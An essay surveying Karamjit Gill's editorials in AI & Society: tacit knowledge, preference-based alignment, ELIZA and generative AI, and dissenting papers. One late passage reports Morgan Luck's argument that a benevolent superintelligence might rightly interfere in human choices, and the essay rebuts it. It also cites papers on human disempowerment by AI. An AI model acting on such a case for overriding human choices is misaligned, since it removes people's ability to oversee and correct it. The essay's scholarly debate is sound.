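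The objection works well against attempts to program morality as a list of conditions. A rule against lying needs exceptions for surprise parties and for murderers at the door, and then rules for recognising those situations. In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson show how to encode moral rules for a computer, but draw on Wittgenstein to argue that this treatment of rule-following has limits. On a common reading of Wittgenstein, a rule cannot determine how it should be applied, because any instruction for applying it is another rule. The toolroom turner's "slow down when it sounds rough" had the same difficulty.

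But developers no longer depend on logical rules, and some never did. Machine ethics, the older project of building moral reasoning into programs, includes "bottom-up" methods that learn from cases as well as "top-down" methods that apply principles, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* explains. The makers of current language models use both. After a model has learned from a great deal of text, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score r, such that

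P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then train the original model to give answers with high scores. Many also write principles in ordinary language and have a model judge answers against them.

*Desired behaviors* (Schwerzmann and Campolo 2025), published in *AI & Society* itself, describes this change. It distinguishes an "is" normativity, the statistical patterns that a model picks up from data, from an "ought" normativity, the values that developers introduce to steer it away from undesired behaviour. Alignment connects the two. If morals are learnt behaviour, as Gill says, learning from examples is a more promising method than logic, so his premise partly supports the people he is criticising.

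Gill made a better objection in *Actionable ethics* (2022), where he says that human values are diverse, social, cultural and contextual, and do not fit the logic of the machine. Training a model on people's comparisons of answers does not settle whose comparisons should count. The model may learn one group's preferences very accurately and still be wrong for another group.

Alignment researchers had already seen this. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), published seven months before *Prediction paradigm*, starts from the fact that people hold different beliefs about value, and looks for principles that treat them fairly and could win widespread support. It separates a minimalist aim, which ties AI to some plausible account of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim of finding the correct or best values for a whole society. Diversity is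 a much smaller obstacle to the minimalist aim than to the maximalist one, where it is serious, because people who disagree about the good life mostly agree that a machine should not help anyone poison them.

LaCroix and Luccioni point out that researchers still have no accepted standard for measuring how ethical an AI system is, although they have many for its technical abilities. Schwerzmann and Campolo go further and argue that the ethics of alignment weakens people's capacity to make substantive ethical judgements and political decisions about living with AI. Their view is close to Gill's, even though their description of the technology undermines his first objection.

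In *Machine learning*, published that October, Gill (2022) also uses the philosopher Evan Selinger's comparison of a perfectly obedient superintelligence to Adolf Eichmann. Such a system would efficiently carry out its owner's goals without a moral compass. This is an argument against treating obedience as the whole of alignment. It doesn't show that alignment is impossible, and it assumes that developers could achieve a version of it.

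Gill's position is not the journal's. The September 2021 issue contains both Robert Sparrow's "Why machines cannot be moral" and Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan's "Making moral machines: why we need artificial moral agents", according to dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 36*. Gill's editorial for that issue is titled "Ethical dilemmas".

### Tacit knowledge after deep learning

Deep learning was a harder test for the human-centred tradition, because it seemed to do what the theory of tacit knowledge had ruled out. Engineers in the 1980s failed to get experts' rules by interviewing them. A neural network needs no interview. It makes a guess about an example, a program measures the error L, and each numerical weight w in the network changes slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

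w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After many examples the network may perform the task well, although nobody has stated a rule and nobody can easily read one off the weights. To imitate the turner, an engineer could record the sound of the lathe along with the moments at which he slows it down. The turner would never have to say what "rough" means.

Image recognition improved enormously once researchers stopped trying to specify what a cat looks like. This refutes the claim that people can mechanise a skill only if they can first put it into words. It is consistent with the explanation that expert systems failed because much knowledge is tacit, and probably strengthens it, since the improvement is what one would expect if people's knowledge of cats was largely tacit.

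The Dreyfus brothers anticipated part of this in the late 1980s. Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* contrasted AI based on symbols with AI based on neural networks. They directed most of their criticism at the symbolic approach, which they traced to Descartes and to Hobbes, who saw reasoning as a kind of calculation. They were more sympathetic to neural networks, but doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it had something like a human body, needs and upbringing.

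In *From judgment to calculation*, Gill (2019) honoured Dreyfus and Weizenbaum as sources of an alternative to the "deterministic narrative" of AI. By then deep learning was overturning several of Dreyfus's claims about what machines could do. Weizenbaum's question about who is responsible for a decision had become more pressing, because a network's makers often couldn't explain its output.

Other defenders of tacit knowledge locate it in society rather than in the individual. Coeckelbergh, writing in *AI & Society*, finds Dreyfus's account of the social side of skill underdeveloped. Satinder Gill similarly argues that tacit knowledge emerges through engagement with others, though researchers have long placed it inside the individual. *The Social Nature of Skills* makes the boldest case. It distinguishes the operational norms of a skill from its social norms. A driver, for instance, has to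 control the car and also know when it is polite to let somebody in. The article concludes that no computer will be fluent in a natural language unless it is fully embedded in human society, and that incremental progress from current technology won't embed it. The sociologist Harry Collins had made nearly the same two claims in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018).

The claim about fluency has failed, at least in any ordinary sense of "fluency", because language models write fluently without having grown up in a society. Collins's defenders can reply that the models acquired a society's knowledge from text its members wrote. That seems right, but it means a machine can acquire a good deal of social knowledge second-hand.

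A narrower argument survives. Training examples record what people did in the situations they met, so a network may fail on a part that nobody has machined before, and its output may give no sign that it is unreliable. Somebody also has to choose the examples and decide which outcomes count as good. These are reasons to keep a skilled turner near the lathe, but they are weaker than the old argument because more data and better methods can reduce the failures, whereas no number of interviews could have extracted the rules.

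### What the ethics editorials ask for

From late 2020 Gill's titles are mostly about ethics. *Ethics of engagement* (Gill, 2020) is a preface made up almost entirely of summaries of other people's articles, and the proposals in it are theirs. Jeff Malpas argues that automated systems appear to offer judgement without responsibility. Giuseppe D'Acquisto wants a trusted central body to receive reports of harmful outcomes, and wants people to resist assigning responsibility to machines. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) later gave a reason to resist this, which is that calling AI models "agentic" can shift blame away from the companies that build them.

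Helen Smith's article, also in that issue, discusses the algorithm that England had just used to adjust teachers' proposed grades after cancelling its school exams in 2020. The adjustments depended partly on each school's past results. Pupils in small classes, which were more common in private schools, were more likely to keep their teachers' grades. The government abandoned the algorithm after protests. Smith feared that accepting it once would have led to its use every year, widening the gap between private schools and disadvantaged ones. The case supports Gill's preference for human judgement, though teachers' grades were far more generous than the exam results of earlier years.

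*Actionable ethics* contains more of Gill's own argument. He says people believe in an "ethical machine" for four reasons: they want solutions free of prejudice, they trust calculation to provide them, they mistake data for objectivity, and they think of machine ethics as an extension of human ethics. He borrows a warning from the sociologist Helga Nowotny, who fears that people will trust the automatic pilot while flying blind in fog. Six years earlier, he had used jet pilots and their cockpit automation as his model of symbiosis.

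Gill asks researchers for "inclusive participation", openness to the past and to uncertainty, and wider public involvement in science. This is vague for an editorial with "actionable" in its title, because he doesn't say who should take part, at what stage, or whether they could stop a project. *Prediction paradigm* was more specific. It asked for assessments of how an algorithm affects society and for data scientists to learn methods from anthropology and sociology. Earlier in 2020 Gill had also passed on some useful questions from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, which a government could put to a supplier without further work. They include whether an algorithm works in new real-world settings, whether something simpler would work as well, and whether the algorithm can detect when its output is unreliable.

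Contributors to the December 2022 issue, which Gill introduced in *Machine learning*, were more concrete again. Adam Andreotta and colleagues suggest that commercial users of personal data could face ethical review similar to that of Australia's research ethics committees. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that the makers of a high-stakes decision must be able to justify it as well as explain it, and that the people affected must be able to contest it. This comes close to Gill's "human windows" of 2013, but Henin and Le Métayer describe the role of the person at the window more clearly.

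Gill closes that editorial with an article by Jakob Mökander and Ralph Schroeder, who found that AI lacked three abilities it would need to advance social theory: turning verbal concepts into knowledge a machine can use, transferring what it has learned to new contexts, and creating and improving concepts independently. They saw no reason why AI should not lead the field if researchers gave it those abilities. The editorial appeared on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

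## Generative AI, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Gill responded to ChatGPT in June 2023. In *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment*, Gill (2023) asks why societies are facing a "cultural crisis" over AI if it has so much to offer medicine, farming and schools.

Gill considers weak global regulation and inadequate ethics, but says more about the culture of the technology companies. He quotes John Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, on people who are "mesmerised" by building something they think might threaten humanity's existence, and who ask governments to regulate it. This is a fair description of that spring. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May for a licensing scheme for powerful models. Two weeks later he signed a statement that listed the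 risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Altman's behaviour is less contradictory than Naughton makes it sound, because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too has good reason to want a law.

The editorial also has Gill's plainest version of the Faustian bargain, in which the devil gets the human soul and people get services that delight them. He doesn't say who the devil is. A year later, in *Machine theology or artificial sainthood!*, Gill (2024) writes that people bargain their souls "with the machine". This wording understates the companies' responsibility, since a chatbot gains nothing from the bargain. An article he introduces in the same editorial is clearer about who benefits. It describes how big technology companies in Russia kept concrete rules out of official policy, and calls the unenforceable ethics codes that remained a "regulatory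 gift".

### Eliza and the artist

Gill opened the journal's 2024 volume with the editorial "Eliza! A reckoning with Cartesian magic", which compares ChatGPT with ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot. Weizenbaum named it after Eliza Doolittle, who learns to pass as a member of high society in Shaw's *Pygmalion*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, when his secretary first tried the program, she asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private. People now call this habit of projecting human qualities onto a machine the "Eliza effect". *The Limits of Computation* also recommends looking back at ELIZA to understand ChatGPT.

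The comparison between ELIZA and LLMs fits their users better than the machines. ELIZA could do almost nothing except return people's sentences to them, so any understanding they found in the conversation was their own. An LLM can find a bug that its user has missed, and projection doesn't explain that. However, the Eliza effect can still occur with a capable chatbot, and it is probably stronger because the user has more reason to think that somebody is there.

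"Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who separated the mind from the body. Gill thinks that people who treat thinking as computation have inherited this mistake, because they suppose that a mind could exist without a body and a life. He ends *Machine theology* with Weizenbaum's warning that humans and computers belong to "separate and incommensurable realms". This replaces the sharp division between mind and body with another between humans and computers, which is an awkward belief for someone who has spent decades trying to design a partnership between people and machines.

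In *Eliza and the artist*, published in April, Gill (2024) turns to people who make things for a living. He relies on a letter about ChatGPT by the songwriter Nick Cave, which the actor Stephen Fry had read in public. Cave argues that a genuine song comes out of suffering, and that ChatGPT has suffered nothing. He also argues that ChatGPT treats the work of creation as an inconvenience on the way to a product, when that struggle gives people's lives depth and meaning.

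The first argument is about where a song comes from, which may not matter to a listener who can't tell the difference. The second argument would hold even if ChatGPT wrote better songs than Cave, because a person who asks for a finished song hasn't spent a month writing one. It is also closer to what Cooley feared for designers, who lose a skill when they stop using it.

### The human as data

*Machine theology* updates Gill's formula again. He writes that the concern in the 1980s was turning judgement into calculation, and that in the 2020s it is "turning the human (outer-inner) into data". His 2020 version was "Human to Calculation". "Outer-inner" presumably covers both what people do and what they feel, which the earlier editorial had already discussed under emotion recognition, so the change is mainly in wording.

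His new example fits generative AI better than the wording does. Some people have made digital clones of themselves, chatbots that are supposed to convey their makers' personality and philosophy to "virtual disciples". Gill calls these clones artificial saints, and writes that it is as if they could "contemplate away" ecstasy, pain and suffering. Such a clone does turn a person into data, though with the person's consent and often at their own expense.

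In a 2025 article that Gill introduced, Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch give a more exact account of what gets lost. When a bank or hospital uses machine learning, they argue, it represents each person as a "statistical individual", a collection of the properties that best predict the outcome. People ordinarily think of themselves in terms of a continuous body, memory and life story. A bank's program may accurately predict whether a woman will repay a loan while ignoring most of what makes her the same person she was ten years ago. The complaint that something is lost therefore applies even when the prediction is accurate, though it doesn't show that the bank decided wrongly.

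### Nadin's claim about mimicry

Gill takes his account of what machines lack from Mihai Nadin, a theorist who studies anticipation in living things. Nadin argued in the journal in 2019 that computation is "closed to meaning" and can therefore mimic the creative aspects of life without being creative. He also argued that living things anticipate, acting on what might happen, whereas artificial ones only react. Nadin says that people impressed by a computer winning at chess have missed the most important thing, that human beings created chess. He calls the belief that everything is an output of computation a theology.

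A hard problem in mathematics makes a good test of this. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, named after two computer scientists, is about how much a quantum computer can save on reading its input. Suppose a quantum algorithm reads the input T times before answering yes or no. The probability that it says yes is a polynomial p in the input bits, of degree d ≤ 2T. Let v be the variance of p over random inputs, and let the influence of a bit be the average squared change in p when that bit flips. The conjecture says that at least one bit has

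influence ≥ (v/d)^C,

where C is a fixed constant. If so, an ordinary computer can read that bit, put its value into p, and look for the next influential bit. It continues until p hardly varies, at which point it knows roughly what the quantum algorithm would answer. For most inputs, this takes at most polynomially more reads than the quantum algorithm needs, so an exponential saving is impossible.

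Specialists worked on the conjecture for well over a decade without finding a proof. Suppose a machine finds one. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, accepts it, and human experts then read and understand it.

If "mimicking" means producing work that resembles creative work but fails close inspection, such a proof would refute Nadin, because the machine had no earlier proof to imitate. A defender could reply, in the spirit of his remark about chess, that people invented the question and the machine only answered it. But Andrew Wiles didn't invent Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody thinks his proof was mimicry.

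Nadin can also hold that no computation is ever creative, whatever it produces, because it has no access to meaning. No theorem could refute that, but it also gives no basis for predicting what machines will be able to do, so Gill can't use it to tell a hospital or a ministry where a machine is likely to fail. Yet he uses it that way when he says, following Nadin, that deep learning is "extremely effective data processing" and is claimed to be more.

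### Evidence on judgement

A proof is an unusually favourable case for a machine because a program can check it. Gill's slogan is about judgement, and a program cannot check much of what people call judgement. A researcher could test something closer to judgement by asking a model to pick the better proposal from each of several pairs of research proposals and comparing its choices with those of experts.

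The test would need many pairs. Random guessing on 100 pairs would match about 50 of the experts' choices, give or take 5, so a model could match 55 by chance, but not 75. The researcher should also give the test to people who know the field, since experts disagree and even a good judge would fall well short of 100.

If a model did well on proofs and badly on research proposals, that would support a narrower version of Gill's claim. The gap would probably exist partly because developers can train a model against a proof checker, and nobody has a checker for research plans. That is a reason to expect models to acquire judgement later than calculation. It wouldn't be evidence that the two are incommensurable realms, since better training might close the gap. The test would also measure only agreement with experts, whose consensus about research can be wrong.

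### What machines can't do and what they shouldn't

Gill's recent editorials, like his old slogan, mix the claim that machines cannot judge with the claim that people should not hand them certain judgements even if machines can make them. Weizenbaum cared most about the second claim, but Gill has mostly argued for the first since ChatGPT. His closing line about separate realms describes what humans and computers are, but does not settle what people may delegate.

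Capability results bear directly only on the first claim. For example, under AI & Society's *Guidelines for Special Issue Proposals*, an editor considers the referees' reports but isn't bound by them. Suppose a model could read a manuscript and its reports and reach the same decision as a panel of good editors 95 times in 100, while a single editor did so 80 times. It would be hard to maintain that the model couldn't judge manuscripts, or at least hard to say what was missing. But an author whose paper it rejected could still want a named person to have read the paper, to give reasons for the decision and to take the blame if it was wrong.

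Still, the second claim becomes harder to defend as machines improve, because refusing to use them can do more harm. An editor's occasional mistake over a rejection letter does little harm, but leaving diagnosis to doctors could lead to deaths if a machine reliably caught tumours they missed. Someone who defends the human decision then has to explain why accountability matters enough to justify those deaths. In many cases, less harm would result if the machine made the diagnosis and a doctor remained answerable for acting on it. Gill's idea of symbiosis would be useful here if he said which part of the decision the doctor must keep.

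### Why the knowledge engineers failed

Gill's editorial for February 2025, *The end AI innocence* (Gill 2025), is a tribute to Richard Ennals, a founding editor of the journal who had spoken at the 1983 Brighton conference. Gill mixes Ennals's words with his own, and it is often hard to tell who is speaking. The "innocence" of the title is Ennals's idea and refers to the 1980s, when people joked that AI was "those bits of Computer Science which do not quite work yet" and researchers could explore ideas without much consequence. Ennals thought exploration had given way to exploitation once billions of people carried the results in their pockets.

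In the mid-1980s, while working at Imperial College and on Alvey, the British government's programme for advanced computing, he proposed a practical alternative called the "Strategic Health Initiative", which would direct the new technology towards medicine. He expected better medical services and a better-trained workforce to bring considerable financial benefits. He also thought researchers would join willingly, since they prefer projects they believe in.

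The familiar explanation for the failure of expert systems is tacit knowledge. The tribute adds that the knowledge engineers assumed there was a single perfect scientific language in which anyone could describe the world explicitly. They would translate each expert's knowledge into this language and store it on a computer. More people would then only need to learn the language, and organisations could do without many of their expensive experts and teachers. Ennals had read Wittgenstein as a student at Cambridge, where he struggled to reconcile the later philosophy with the earlier, and he could not accept the logical positivists' view that language serves only to describe the world.

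On this account, the engineers asked experts for something they couldn't put into words, and also chose the wrong kind of language. Later history supports this fairly well. LLMs learned from ordinary, ambiguous writing, and they do far better than systems that required everything in a formal notation. Ennals was right to call ambiguity "a priceless resource", but he thought that handling it was a job for humans, and machines now handle a good deal of it.

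*AI and the expert*, which Gill introduced in *Machine theology*, starts from the fact that highly trained experts routinely make judgements they can't explain. Human-centred writers had often used this fact to defend experts against machines. The article instead asks when people may accept an AI system that can't explain itself, since they already accept such judgements from experts. The question is reasonable, and human-centred writers have no easy reply. Their best one is probably about responsibility again, because a surgeon who can't explain a decision can still lose her licence over it.

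### The other editors

Satinder Gill's editorial of September 2023 is more specific than Karamjit Gill's editorials about how LLMs might affect ordinary skill. She writes that in the 1980s people worried about deskilling at work, even among applied mathematicians. Now, she says, companies are automating art and writing, and people are adjusting, without noticing, to tools that supposedly adjust to them.

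She also doubts that opening the "black box" of an algorithm would help much. In Japanese Bunraku theatre, the puppeteers stand in full view, but the audience soon stops noticing them and watches the puppets. Users could likewise know exactly how a chatbot works and still respond to it as a character, much as Weizenbaum's secretary did. Her description of the technology is weaker. She says most contemporary systems rest on discrete rules, and that interfaces can recognise only gestures designers have defined beforehand. That was a fair complaint about older interfaces, but a neural network can learn its own categories from examples.

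Larry Stapleton, an Irish researcher in human-centred systems, wrote an editorial in October 2025. Two months later, in *The machine in the manuscript*, Shin, Suchanová and colleagues (2025) discussed the dilemmas that AI creates for editors. Three of the six co-authors, Jeffrey White, Liam Magee and Manh-Tung Ho, also had other articles in that year's volume. Contributors had already disagreed on the subject. In March, Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama had asked in the title of a short piece in the journal why academics shouldn't be more tolerant of ChatGPT in academic writing.

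Gill still appears to be editor-in-chief. The journal's guidelines list him in that role, as did its Wikipedia entry, *AI & society*, in March 2026. The entry is weak evidence because it also calls the journal a quarterly, although there were eight issues in 2025. QUT, an Australian university, says in its *Announcement* that its professor Marcus Foth has become an associate editor. He will work with both Gills, and with Xin Wei Sha on Curmudgeon Corner, the journal's section for critical opinion pieces.

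### Dissent in the journal

An editor's introduction is a poor guide to a journal this large, whose papers don't share a single stance. The February 2025 issue has more than seventy items over 900 pages, according to dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 40*. Gill's editorial introduces nine of them. It omits, among others, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's "Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe" and Petr Specián and Lucy Císar Brown's opinion piece "Give the machine a chance, human experts ain't that great...". The following month's issue includes Leonard Dung's "The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI".

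Some contributors want a closer union with machines than Gill does. In *Machine theology* he summarises an article on whether AI devices could become part of a person, as an arm or a heart is. If they did, the manufacturer would lose its property rights in the device, and the owner would be as responsible for its outputs as for desires that come from her unconscious. Gill reports this without objecting, a page before he endorses Weizenbaum's separate realms.

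Morgan Luck challenges the claim that some power should stay with people however good the machines are. He is responding to Robert Sparrow, who argued in the journal that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master. Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, a slave whose kind owner never gives an order is still unfree, because the owner could give one at any moment. Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would have the same power over everyone, whatever its intentions.

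Luck accepts that people might lose some freedom, but doubts that this would be so bad if the AI left them as much freedom as possible and interfered only for the right reasons. He asks readers to imagine an alien civilisation advanced enough to interfere in human choices, and so wise and benevolent that it would do so only when that was right. Wishing that no such civilisation existed seems to him "a particularly egregious instance of anthropocentricity". He isn't especially confident that a super-AI would act this way.

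The alien example makes Luck's argument look stronger than it is, because Luck can stipulate that the aliens are benevolent. People who build a superintelligence have to find out whether it is benevolent, and may not get a second chance if they are wrong. Someone could be glad that benevolent aliens exist and still think it reckless to try to create such beings. Luck does show, however, that the objection to domination needs more than unequal power to support it, unless one is also prepared to regret that the aliens exist. "There is no 'AI' in 'Freedom' or in 'God'", by Polychronis Koutsakis and Despoina Giannakaki, came out a month later and seems, judging by its title, to be a reply.

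Mark Ryan's "We're only human after all", from March 2025, challenges the journal's founding idea. He notes that universities, technology companies and bodies such as the OECD have adopted the phrase "human-centred AI", and he uses Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* to question their assumptions. Foucault argued that "man", as both the subject and the foundation of knowledge, is a fairly recent invention. Ryan doubts that merging humans with AI is desirable and unproblematic, that humans are currently missing from the centre of AI, and that more human control will make AI less biased. The first doubt applies to Gill's idea of symbiosis, at least in the version with the fighter pilot's helmet. The third is a good one, because the prejudice in police and hiring records came from people.

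Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, gives much of the best available reply in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025). She agrees with Ryan that humans are already at the centre of AI, and argues that it can't be any other way. In her view, AI is a relationship in which an artefact appears to do people's cognitive work, so even an abacus or an alarm clock is relevant. But she still thinks it worth asking how the relationship affects the people in it. It can enhance their abilities, harmlessly replace some of their labour (as the alarm clock replaced the person who woke workers by knocking on their windows), or harmfully displace their thinking.

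Cooley could have given a similar answer. His human-centred lathe depended on whether a particular turner could control the machine and would still have his skill in ten years, not on a theory of man. Ryan's criticism applies much less to Cooley's work than to the slogans of companies and international bodies. It also applies less to his work than to Gill's recent editorials, which often refer to "the human" but rarely to anyone in particular.
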